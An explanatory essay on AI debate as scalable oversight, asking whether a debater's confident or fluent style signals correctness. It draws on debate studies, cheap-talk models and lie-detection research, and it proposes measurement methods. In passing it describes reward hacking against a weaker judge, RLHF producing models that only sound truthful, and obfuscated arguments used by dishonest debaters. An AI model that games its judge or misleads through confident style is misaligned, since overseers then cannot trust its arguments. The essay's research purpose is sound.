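# Whether confidence and fluency are evidence of correctness in AI argument

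## The question and the terms it needs

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever is checking them. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Judges need the debate because they usually cannot check the answer directly, but they also notice how confident and fluent the arguments sound. How much weight they should give those impressions is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how developers trained the models.

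Suppose a judge must decide whether an old lease let the tenant sublet the upper floor, and only the two debaters can see the lease. One debater writes: "The lease forbids subletting. Clause 9 settles the matter, and nothing later in the document changes it." The other writes: "I think subletting was probably allowed. Clause 9 does forbid it, but a later amendment, if I am reading it correctly, seems to lift the ban for the upper floor." The amendment is real, so the hedging debater is correct.

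The debater arguing for the correct answer is the *honest debater*, and its opponent is the *dishonest debater*. These names refer only to the side each one argues, so an honest debater may have received its answer at random and may be one that would give the other answer if asked.

*Expressed confidence* is how sure the wording sounds, from hedged to emphatic. It differs from a stated percentage, from the probabilities a model computes internally, and from how sure the judge feels afterwards. *Fluency* is how clear, well organised and easy to read an argument is. In the lease case, the dishonest debater is both more confident and more fluent. Both are *style cues*, features of presentation that can change while the claims and evidence stay the same. Length and jargon are others. If an editor changed the honest speech to "Subletting was allowed, because an amendment lifts the clause 9 ban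 for the upper floor", the judge would have nearly the same evidence. The edit would remove the word "probably", which is a small claim about the odds that a judge might want to know.

Without the hedging debater, the judge hears that clause 9 forbids subletting and learns nothing more unless they think to ask about amendments. In this set-up, called a *consultancy*, one model or person argues without an opponent for an answer that is correct half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. Judges in the study answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, with help from human experts who had. Judges picked the correct answer 84% of the time when two experts debated and 74% of the time with a single consultant. In about half of the consultancies where the judge picked the wrong answer,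 the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The difference is that the consultant, unlike an ordinary assistant, is instructed to argue for a wrong answer half the time. For that reason, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) cautions that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat.

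### The premise of debate is about winning

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be identical. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

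Their holiday example, a debate about where to go on vacation, clarifies this claim. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by replying that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, but Bob regains it by pointing out that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's impression changes with each reply, and the debate continues even when the judge feels able to decide. Debate is supposed to favour the truth because a false claim will eventually be refuted. Until then, the truth may or may not sound more convincing.

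In their main experiment, two agents looked at a picture of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to an image classifier, which served as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six and the lying agent had to name its digit in advance. The agents used no language, so the result shows that the correct side can have a large advantage without any help from style.

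A correct verdict also does not determine how the winning debater words the argument. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and an opponent may challenge any of them. Small slants in the reports did not change who won. A debater could therefore keep winning while choosing which true things to mention, how to frame them and in what order.

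Irving and colleagues worried about presentation. They hoped that, with the best play, "convincing" would come to mean subtle arguments and counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship", and they conceded that training a very capable system to convince people sounds dangerous. They suggested that when a case rests on several weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated their confidence in it. Under that rule, the hedging debater in the lease case loses nothing by admitting doubt about the amendment, and an opponent could attack the phrase "settles the matter" as an overstatement.

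The evidence for the premise is mixed so far. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates between AI models over the same kind of stories, and models won more often when arguing for the correct answer. Human judges who had not read the story reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% with no help. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how often the judge picked a debater's answer, and debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. A debater can win this way with good evidence and clumsy prose, so the results don't show that the correct side sounds better.

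When debaters have no hidden text to quote from, whether debate helps depends a lot on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultancy left it about the same. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and some lost accuracy.

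### Validity, reliance and added value

Someone who asks whether tone matters in a debate may be asking whether it correlates with correctness, whether it influences judges, or whether it helps a judge who has read the argument carefully. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

The *validity* of a cue is how well it separates correct from incorrect arguments, and *reliance* on a cue is how far it moves the judge's verdict, whether or not the cue is valid. Psychologists have drawn this distinction for decades, following Egon Brunswik's "lens model" of how people infer what they cannot observe from cues they can. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) illustrates it with a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and the size of nearby buildings. Brunswik's "ecological validity"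 is how accurately such a cue represents the true height, and "cue utilization" is the weight the tourist gives it. The guesses become good when the weight matches the cue's accuracy, which can happen in this example because a guide reveals the true height after every guess.

A debate judge often doesn't learn which answer was correct. Michael and colleagues told their judges after each debate, but they note that such feedback may not be available once a debate system is in real use. Without it, a judge can go on trusting a worthless cue indefinitely.

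Research on lie detection shows why it is useful to distinguish a cue's validity from people's reliance on it. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested two explanations for why people are poor at spotting lies: they rely on invalid cues, or valid cues are scarce. Training people could help if they rely on the wrong cues, but it will not do much if there is little to detect. The meta-analysis also found a correlation of .59 between how incompetent speakers seemed and how deceptive people judged them to be. People therefore rely strongly on apparent incompetence, but the correlation by itself is not evidence of whether liars do seem incompetent.

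Debate experiments contain small amounts of both kinds of evidence. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict and attributed 13% to judges who gave too much weight to superficial behaviours they associated with honest debaters, and 8% to judges swayed by rhetoric and style. There were only about two dozen such debates, so these percentages represent roughly three cases and two cases. The tally shows that judges sometimes rely on style, but not how often they are right to do so, because it leaves out every debate in which the same habits led the judge to the correct answer.

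In the same experiment, the time a debater took to write a speech seemed to be a valid cue, but judges could not use it. Dishonest debaters often took longer, so the designers withheld both speeches until both debaters had submitted them. They wanted to know what judges could learn from the arguments, and a slow reply would have pointed to the dishonest debater.

The *added value* of a cue is how much it improves the verdict of a judge who has already weighed the claims and evidence. A cue with good validity can have no added value. Suppose debaters who sound sure about leases are usually correct because they usually have a clause to quote. A judge who has read and understood the clause already has most of the information the tone could provide, so giving extra credit for the tone counts the same evidence twice. A judge who cannot understand the clause might still benefit from considering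 the tone.

So added value depends on what the judge does with the argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with a critic that could agree or disagree with each answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge treated its speeches as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize". In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. A judge who treats speeches as testimony has little to judge by except who disagrees and how they put it, so style probably has the most influence in that case.

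### Where the argument comes from

The validity of a style cue may also depend on why the model is arguing for its answer.

Sometimes a model gives its own answer and may defend it, as an ordinary assistant does. Researchers call experiments that test this "open debate" and "open consultancy". A hedge might then reflect real uncertainty in the model.

In many debate experiments, though, the researchers assign the sides. Irving and colleagues wanted agents to choose their own answers, but Michael and colleagues assigned them so that every debate would have one correct and one incorrect side, and Khan and colleagues did the same. A model with an assigned side is told to persuade, and its wording may have little to do with what it would say if asked neutrally. A model arguing for the correct answer also doesn't necessarily believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) raise this objection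 to earlier experiments in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They argue that a model convinced of a false answer is not lying when it defends that answer, and may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth.

To separate the two, they first measured what the models believed. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's position changed, which left 145. A *belief-aligned argument* is one for the position a model holds when asked neutrally, whether or not that position is correct. The honest debater in the lease case could be arguing against its own belief, which might explain its hedges.

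Developers also train some models to win approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and developers use those ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model until its outputs get high scores from the reward model. Michael and colleagues warn that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces models that "merely *sound* truthful".

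Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with another model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model judge each solution to a maths problem eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. Any such judge makes some systematic errors, and a model can earn reward by exploiting them without being right more often. This is called *reward hacking*. If the judge favours confident prose, training will reward that too.

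These situations overlap in practice. Khan and colleagues note that all their debaters had been through RLHF before being assigned a side. They add that such models lean towards honesty and that the results may not carry over to deceptive ones. Findings about assistants answering in their own voice may also not apply to debaters assigned a side, let alone to debaters trained against the judge.

### What a judge risks either way

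If a cue is valid and has added value, a judge who ignores it throws evidence away, and the loss is greatest when the arguments leave the judge undecided. Suppose the surer-sounding debater is correct in 60 of every 100 debates that look evenly matched on the evidence. A judge who goes by tone gets 60 of them right, while one who ignores tone and tosses a coin gets about 50. Judges still have a respectable reason to ignore style, since a debater can adopt a confident tone without effort.

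Now suppose developers train the debaters on that judge's verdicts, and dishonest debaters gain more than honest ones from learning to sound sure. If the surer side is now correct in only 40 of those 100 debates, the judge who still goes by tone does worse than the coin, and can't tell without the answers. The judge's errors are also no longer random like the coin's, because close verdicts go to whichever debater has learned to write confident prose.

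## Why the correct side might sound surer, and why it might not

Whether a sentence is true doesn't determine how sure it sounds. If the correct side of a debate sounds surer, it must be because of what the debater knows, how hard its job is, or what it risks by exaggerating. Each of these causes depends on conditions that some debates don't meet.

### Speakers who know more can commit more

Someone who has read the lease can say "clause 9 forbids it", while someone who has only heard about it will probably start with "I think". If people's wording reflects how much they know, a listener can use it to tell who knows more. Thomas and McFadyen (1995) modelled this idea using game theory in *The Confidence Heuristic*. In their model, two people must choose an option together, the same option is best for both, and each has private information that may be good or poor. The model assumes that people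 express confidence in proportion to how sure they are and that listeners find confident speakers more persuasive. Under those assumptions, the pair reliably reaches the best choice, even if neither can explain what they know.

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, ran the first published test of whether knowledge makes people more confident and thereby more persuasive. Pairs of students tried to pick a suspect out of nine photographs. One partner had a police composite that closely resembled the suspect, and the other had one that didn't look much like anyone. They could talk but couldn't show each other the composites. Each earned 40p if both chose the suspect, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed. Students' reported confidence averaged 70 out of 100 with the good composite and 57 with the poor one. The better-informed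 partner's choice prevailed in 61% of trials and the other partner's in 32%.

In two further experiments the students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third, and the better-informed partner prevailed about 85% of the time. The results didn't differ significantly between pairs who talked face to face and pairs who used instant messages, so the effect doesn't require partners to see or hear each other. Pulford and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence and left the wording to the students, so some of the persuasion may have come from what partners described rather than how sure they sounded. That is less likely with the shapes, where there was little to describe. The effect was also weaker when the task involved faces, where partners could give reasons.

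Timing was part of the signal. In the last experiment, partners with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials, and people who answered first tended to prevail whether their evidence was strong or weak. A judge who receives both speeches at once, as in Michael and colleagues' human debates, doesn't get that cue.

People with poor evidence can also sound fairly sure. When Pulford and colleagues tested the shapes on people working alone, those with useless evidence chose the target 53% of the time, about what guessing would produce, but their confidence averaged above 70%. People who had strong evidence and chose correctly averaged 88%.

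The heuristic also requires that speaker and listener want the same outcome, and this condition matters more for debate. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but the customer has little reason to trust the dealer's confidence. In a debate, the honest debater wants the same verdict as the judge and the dishonest debater is in the dealer's position, but the judge doesn't know which debater is which.

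### True claims need less repair

Sounding sure could also be linked to being correct when speaker and judge want different things, because a false case may be harder to defend. The dishonest debater in the lease case opens smoothly, but once the opponent quotes the amendment, it has to argue that the amendment is void or covers a different floor, and each new claim must fit the rest of the lease. The honest debater can keep quoting the lease, so after a few exchanges it might sound steadier, even if it began with "I think".

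This needs a detailed record and an opponent who finds the contradictions. In a single speech, the dishonest debater can simply leave out the amendment, which takes no invention. The extra work may also happen before the judge reads anything, as suggested by the slower writing of dishonest debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues. A writer with enough time can produce a text that shows no sign of that work.

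### When exaggeration is free

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied such messages from a better-informed sender to a receiver whose decision affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

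Their standard example, also used in Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008), shows why. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants an action higher than it by a fixed amount, *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the sender can credibly report only whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Senders with lower numbers prefer "below", and those with higher numbers prefer "above". If the receiver believed more precise reports, senders would overstate their numbers. Once *b* reaches 0.25, messages carry no information if lying has no penalty.

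According to lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare, if sender and receiver have the same interests, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If their interests are exactly opposed, neither is better off in any equilibrium than if the sender had talked nonsense. A debater with an assigned side wants the judge to choose its answer whether or not it is correct. If an emphatic tone has no drawback and wins more often, and debaters know this, both sides will adopt it, and the judge can no longer use it to tell them apart.

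### A small example with a cost

Confidence can again be evidence of correctness if sounding confident hurts the wrong side more than the right side. Suppose the consultant in a consultancy is correct half the time, knows whether its answer is correct, and can write either an emphatic speech or a hedged one. The judge accepts an answer only if the speech is emphatic, and the consultant gets 10 points if its answer is accepted.

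An emphatic speech takes 2 points from a consultant with the correct answer, for the effort of finding the right clause. It takes 12 from a consultant with the wrong answer, which has to invent support and may be penalized if someone catches it. A hedged speech takes no points from either. After these deductions, the consultant with the correct answer gains 8 points by being emphatic and nothing by hedging, so it writes the emphatic speech. The consultant with the wrong answer would lose 2 points overall by being emphatic, so it hedges. The judge's rule therefore works perfectly, and neither type of consultant would gain by switching.

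If the wrong side's penalty for an emphatic speech falls to 2, both types gain 8 from writing one, so both do. The judge then hears the same tone every time, and the speaker is right half the time. The speech still carries a penalty, but an equal penalty can't separate speakers who want acceptance equally.

In between, emphasis is partial evidence of correctness. If the wrong side loses 12 points by being emphatic in 40% of cases and only 2 in the rest, an emphatic speech is more likely to be right than wrong, but the judge will often be mistaken.

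| Cost to the correct side | Cost to the wrong side | Who is emphatic | Chance that an emphatic speech is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | Only the correct side | 100% |
| 2 | 12 in 40% of cases, otherwise 2 | The correct side, and the wrong side in 60% of cases | 62.5% |
| 2 | 2 | Both sides | 50% |

Higher stakes have the same effect as making it easier to sound sure. If acceptance is worth 15 points, a consultant with the wrong answer still gains 3 after losing the full 12 for sounding sure, so both sides would sound sure. Tone may therefore stop being informative when a lot depends on the verdict, even if it was informative at lower stakes.

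### Inflated claims can still be informative

Real speakers can sound sure to many different degrees, and Kartik analysed the continuous case. As in the earlier set-up, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, but the sender now states a particular number, and the sender's payoff falls by *k* times the square of the gap between the claim and the truth. If *k* is zero, misstating the number carries no penalty. As *k* becomes very large, senders come close to telling the truth.

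For values of *k* between those extremes, almost every sender exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and discounts for it, so it is not systematically fooled. A sender who told the truth would get the same discount and look worse than it is, so even a sender who would rather be accurate has to exaggerate.

Suppose that *b* is 0.5, so that free talk would convey nothing, and *k* is 1. By Kartik's equations, a sender whose true number is 0.2 claims about 0.53, and the receiver correctly reads this as 0.2. A sender at 0.39 claims about 0.79. Senders above roughly 0.39 all claim the maximum of 1, because they have no room left to outbid the senders just below them, and the receiver can't tell which of them is which. If *k* falls to 0.25 or less, every sender claims 1. A judge in the receiver's position could learn a lot from comparing moderate claims, but much less from comparing speakers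 who all sound completely certain.

Kartik lists three deterrents to lying, and each has a rough counterpart in debate. Someone may check the claim later and penalise the speaker, as an opponent does by quoting the amendment. Falsifying also takes effort, although the effort may be negligible for a model that can write a page in seconds. Finally, people dislike lying even when it takes no effort and carries no penalty, which in a model would correspond to reluctance that developers trained into it. Training a model to win can weaken any of these deterrents.

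In Kartik's model, the possibility that the receiver is gullible can itself discourage lying. A sender who wants the action to be only a little too high risks overshooting if the receiver takes the claim literally. This doesn't deter debaters, who want the judge to be as convinced as possible and therefore can't overshoot.

### How people sound when they lie

Research on human deception tests whether such difficulties show in speech. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues. Liars came across as less certain than truth-tellers, with a *d* of 0.30, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.30 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would sound less certain than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 58% of the time. Most cues were weaker, and the median effect was about 0.10.

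The same meta-analysis gives a judge little reason to trust a speaker for being polished. Truth-tellers sounded slightly surer than liars, but they were also less fluent in two small ways. They corrected themselves spontaneously more often (*d* = 0.29) and more often admitted that they couldn't remember something (*d* = 0.42).

The link between lying and uncertainty may also be weaker in writing. DePaulo and colleagues combined ratings that covered voice as well as words, and a voice can shake even when the wording is firm. *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies that used software to count linguistic cues, found that liars showed signs of greater mental effort, used more negative emotion and distanced themselves more from events, but it did not find that they expressed more uncertainty. This meta-analysis is the closer comparison for AI debates, where the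 judge usually reads text.

Even the small effects may be overestimates. A study with few participants can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is high, and journals tend to publish significant results, so published estimates are too high on average. *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) used simulations to examine how much this could have distorted the research on deception cues. It concluded that many effects may be greatly inflated, and that the literature can't show whether a given effect is real or a false positive.

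The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues found that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and tentative phrases such as "I guess" could together identify deceptive public appeals with 90% accuracy. But when ten Brinke tried the cues on new cases, they didn't work, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025).

The amount of detail has held up better as a sign of truth-telling. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a later estimate that truth-tellers give more details (*d* = 0.55) and calls this the best of the frequently studied verbal cues. But details are mostly content, so a judge can ask about them and an opponent can dispute them, which they can't do with a firm tone.

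Taken at face value, this research would justify a slight preference for speakers who sound sure and almost no preference for writers who do. It also concerns people who know they are lying, and a dishonest debater may not know that it is.

### What can break the link

Assigning sides removes the most natural reason for confidence to go with correctness. In the experiments by Pulford and colleagues, better-informed students were surer because they had looked at a better picture and were free to name the face it resembled. An assigned debater defends an answer because it was told to. If both debaters have read the lease, they know the same things, and nothing in the assignment makes one of them more confident. Confidence can then be linked to correctness only if the false case is harder to make or if a debater stands to lose something by making it emphatically.

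Careful experts often hedge claims that are true. A lawyer who knows the lease well also knows about the amendment, the doubt over its wording and the court decision that might matter, and so says "probably". Someone who has read only clause 9 sees no reason to hedge. In the small example, the correct side might lose 12 points by being emphatic, because it would have to drop qualifications it believes in, while the wrong side might lose only 2. If the judge still accepts every emphatic speech, all of those speeches will come from the wrong side.

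In many AI debates, one model writes both speeches. Two human debaters differ in talent, and the better writer may be on either side. Using a single model removes that difference, so any consistent gap in style must come from the side it is arguing. This might make a small gap easier to detect. But if the model can write a fluent, confident case for anything, the two speeches may not differ in style at all.

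The hardest case for the honest side is when it knows its opponent is wrong but can't show where. Barnes (2020) described this in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, which grew out of practice debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the faulty one, even with good reason to reject the conclusion. These *obfuscated arguments*, as Barnes calls them, are a problem for Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

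A debater might defend a design for a perpetual motion machine with 200 calculations of the forces on its parts. An honest opponent knows from the conservation of energy that the machine can't run forever, so at least one calculation must be wrong. But each looks plausible, and the judge has time to examine only one. If only one is wrong and the opponent has to guess which, the judge will find a correct calculation 199 times out of 200 and may conclude that the objection had no basis.

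Here the honest debater is sure of the conclusion but unsure about every step, while the opponent can sound sure of both. An accurate reply would be "one of these calculations is wrong, and I don't know which", but that sounds like an excuse. The judge can't simply reward that reply, because a dishonest debater facing a long and valid argument can give the same one.

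## How to measure the signal and what a weak one is worth

There are reasons both for and against expecting the correct side to sound surer, so the way to find out how particular debaters behave is to measure it. This requires a set of debates in which the experimenter knows the correct answer and the judge doesn't, and someone who hasn't seen the answers to score how sure each speech sounds.

### Collecting and scoring the speeches

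The experimenter starts with questions that have settled answers the judge can't easily check, such as lease disputes that a court has already decided. For each question, the same model writes one speech for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer, with the same instructions, documents and word limit. The wrong answer has to be plausible, because if it is absurd, the speech for the correct answer may sound better for reasons that won't apply to harder questions. A model's tone varies from one attempt to the next, so it helps to collect several speeches per side. It also helps to randomise which side speaks first.

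Raters then score the style. They shouldn't know which side is correct, and ideally they shouldn't be able to work it out, because a rater who recognises the right answer may find its wording more confident. This is a particular risk when the rater is a strong AI model.

Experimenters should decide beforehand what counts as style. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) audited AI systems that decide what remedy a consumer complaint deserves. Priest sorted the features of each text in advance into delivery (vocabulary and politeness), structure (coherence and chronology) and content (the evidence cited). Fluency includes some delivery and some structure, so it is worth scoring the two separately.

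Expressed confidence is hard to score one speech at a time. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that existing software gave nearly every text a high certainty score, which made it hard to tell moderately certain texts from very certain ones. They instead had a language model compare texts in pairs, in both orders, and counted contradictory answers as ties. Human raters agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's ratings tracked the average human rating better than a typical individual's did. Belem and colleagues validated this method only for pairs of texts making the same claim, so an experimenter would need to validate it again for debaters, who make opposing claims. The experimenter should also average several raters, because random scoring errors make a cue look less valid than it is.

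### From scores to a likelihood ratio

Suppose the raters find the honest debater more confident in 600 of 1,000 debates and the dishonest debater more confident in the other 400. The cue points to the correct side 60% of the time and the wrong side 40%, so its likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. A judge with no other information should multiply even odds by 1.5, which gives 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the more confident debater is correct.

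AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. If every comparison is between two speeches on the same question, AUROC is the share of debates in which the honest debater scores higher, with ties counted as half. Here it is 0.60. An AUROC that compares speeches across questions can be quite different, because a model may sound sure about every question on leases and hesitant about every question on patents. Many of those comparisons would then reflect the topic rather than which speech is correct.

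A debate judge needs the within-question figure. A consultancy judge hears only one speech, so they need to know how often a kind of wording appears in correct speeches and in incorrect ones. If 45% of correct speeches are emphatic and 30% of incorrect ones are, an emphatic speech has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of correctness.

AUROC summarises the whole range of scores in one number, so it can hide that some scores are more informative than others. A slight gap in confidence between debaters might have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and a wide gap a ratio of 3. With enough debates, the experimenter can calculate a ratio for each size of gap.

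Measuring a weak signal takes many debates. If a cue picks the correct side in 60% of 100 debates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the cue might be barely better than chance. With 1,000 debates, the interval runs from 57% to 63%. Extra speeches on the same question add less information than new questions, because they share that question's peculiarities.

### What pairing removes

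A model giving its own answers may hedge more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Its confidence would then help show which answers need checking, but this wouldn't help a judge choose between two debaters arguing over the same question. When every question has one correct speech and one incorrect speech, the two sets of speeches cover equally hard questions, so difficulty alone can't make the correct ones sound more confident on average.

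Using one model for both sides also removes the effect of differences between models, which can be large. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous AI answers. Before they accounted for which model wrote each answer, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning. Afterwards, the figure was 11%. For average sentence length, it fell from 24% to 2%, so much of the apparent preference for long sentences was a preference for the models that write them.

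Pairing doesn't remove differences in length or in the amount of evidence quoted. The honest debater in a lease dispute may have more clauses to cite, and a speech full of clause numbers tends to sound sure, so evidence can easily be mistaken for a confident tone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much it changed people's minds. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its advantage.

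A word limit roughly controls for length. The experimenter can also count quotations and compare debates in which both sides have the same number. That adjustment makes sense if the judge can weigh the quoted clauses, because a tone that only reflects how many there are then adds nothing.

### What a 60% cue is worth

Suppose again that the honest debater sounds surer in 60% of debates, and assume that tone and evidence are independent given the truth. That is, once we know which side is correct, tone doesn't help us predict how strong the evidence looks.

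A judge who has weighed the evidence favours one side at 4 to 1 (80%), then notices that the other side sounds surer. If sounding surer shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, they should fall to about 2.7 to 1 (73%). If the favoured side had sounded surer, they would have risen to 6 to 1 (86%). The verdict is the same in both cases, because tone can reverse it only when the evidence favours one side by less than 1.5 to 1. The adjustment still matters if the judge reports a probability or has to decide whether to ask for another round.

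Nearly all the benefit of following the surer debater comes from close debates. Suppose 30% of debates are exact ties on content and the rest are clear enough that tone can't reverse the verdict. Out of 1,000 debates, 300 are ties, and a judge who tosses a coin gets 150 of these right on average. If the honest debater sounds surer in 60% of the ties, a judge who follows the surer debater gets 180 right, which raises overall accuracy by 3 percentage points. If the honest debater sounds surer in only 40%, that judge gets 120 right, which lowers overall accuracy by 3 points compared with tossing a coin.

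Confidence helps a judge less in a near-tie than in an exact tie. If the evidence makes one side 55% likely to be correct, a judge who goes by the evidence alone is right 55% of the time. Following the more confident debater raises that to 60%, a gain of 5 points compared with 10 in an exact tie. If the evidence already makes one side 60% likely to be correct, following the more confident debater gains nothing.

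To confirm a gain this small, an experimenter should look at the ties directly. A hundred debates would contain about 30 ties, and a 60% success rate on 30 ties has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Why overlap shrinks the gain

The assumption of independence overstates how useful the cue is. If the honest debater sounds surer because it has a better clause to quote, the difference in tone will be greatest where the evidence is already decisive. In a tied debate, neither side has a better clause, so neither has that reason to sound surer. The table keeps the cue's overall validity at 60% and varies which debates that validity comes from.

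| Honest debater surer in tied debates | Honest debater surer in other debates | Honest debater surer overall | Accuracy gained by breaking ties on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 3 points |
| 55% | 62% | 60% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 64% | 60% | None |

Measuring only the overall figure would not reveal the difference between these cases. Overlap also makes judges overconfident. If tone adds no information beyond what the clause shows, a judge with odds of 4 to 1 should stay 80% sure, but multiplying those odds by 1.5 for tone would make the judge 86% sure.

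Overlap doesn't always have to work this way. Tone would be worth more than 3 points if honest debaters sounded especially sure in debates where the judge found the evidence evenly balanced, perhaps because they understood a document the judge couldn't. Tone's added value therefore has to be tested separately from its validity.

### Regressing correctness on style and content

One test uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. For each debate, the experimenter records how far side A exceeds side B in content and in style, and fits

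log-odds that A is correct = *c* × (content difference) + *s* × (style difference).

In the worked example, content at 4 to 1 contributes log 4, or about 1.39, and a contrary tone subtracts log 1.5, or about 0.41, leaving 0.98, which corresponds to the 73% found above. If *s* is clearly positive when style is the only input but falls to about zero once content is included, tone added no information beyond the content. The experimenter should then check the equation's accuracy on debates that weren't used to fit it, because a style term can be statistically significant without changing many verdicts.

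The content score could be the probability a judge gives after reading a bare list of each side's claims and quotations. If that list leaves out something the real judge would have noticed, *s* will include its effect, and style will look more useful than it is. If the judge scores the original speeches instead, tone may already have influenced the score. The regression then tests whether the judge gives tone the right weight, and a negative *s* means the judge gives it too much.

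Published regressions cover parts of this test. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used the phrases in a model's reasoning to predict the probability the model gave its answer and, in a separate regression, whether the answer was correct. Comparing the two can identify phrases associated with high confidence but not with accuracy, though neither regression includes a separate content score. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) modeled content and style together in 118 formal debates between people and predicted the winner 73.7% of the time, but the audience chose the winners, so the result is about persuasion rather than correctness.

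The best-known regressions of this type produce leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into a strength rating for each AI model. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added to the statistical model the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. The adjusted rating estimates how often a model would win if its answers matched its opponent's on those four features. Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025)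 extended the method to sentiment.

These rankings show how strongly presentation correlates with winning votes, which is evidence about how much voters rely on it. They can't show whether voters are wrong to favour it, because they don't use known answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also be better, for instance because they include worked reasoning. Adjusting for length would then penalise a model for explaining its answers.

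Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusting rankings for formatting makes them agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Agreement was slightly lower on all seven tests. For example, the rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of model ability, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. If formatting were only a distraction, the adjustment should generally have improved agreement. But none of the differences was statistically clear, so formatting may be a bias, a sign of quality or some of each. The adjustment can greatly change the rank of individual models. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and one Mistral model from 2nd to 28th.

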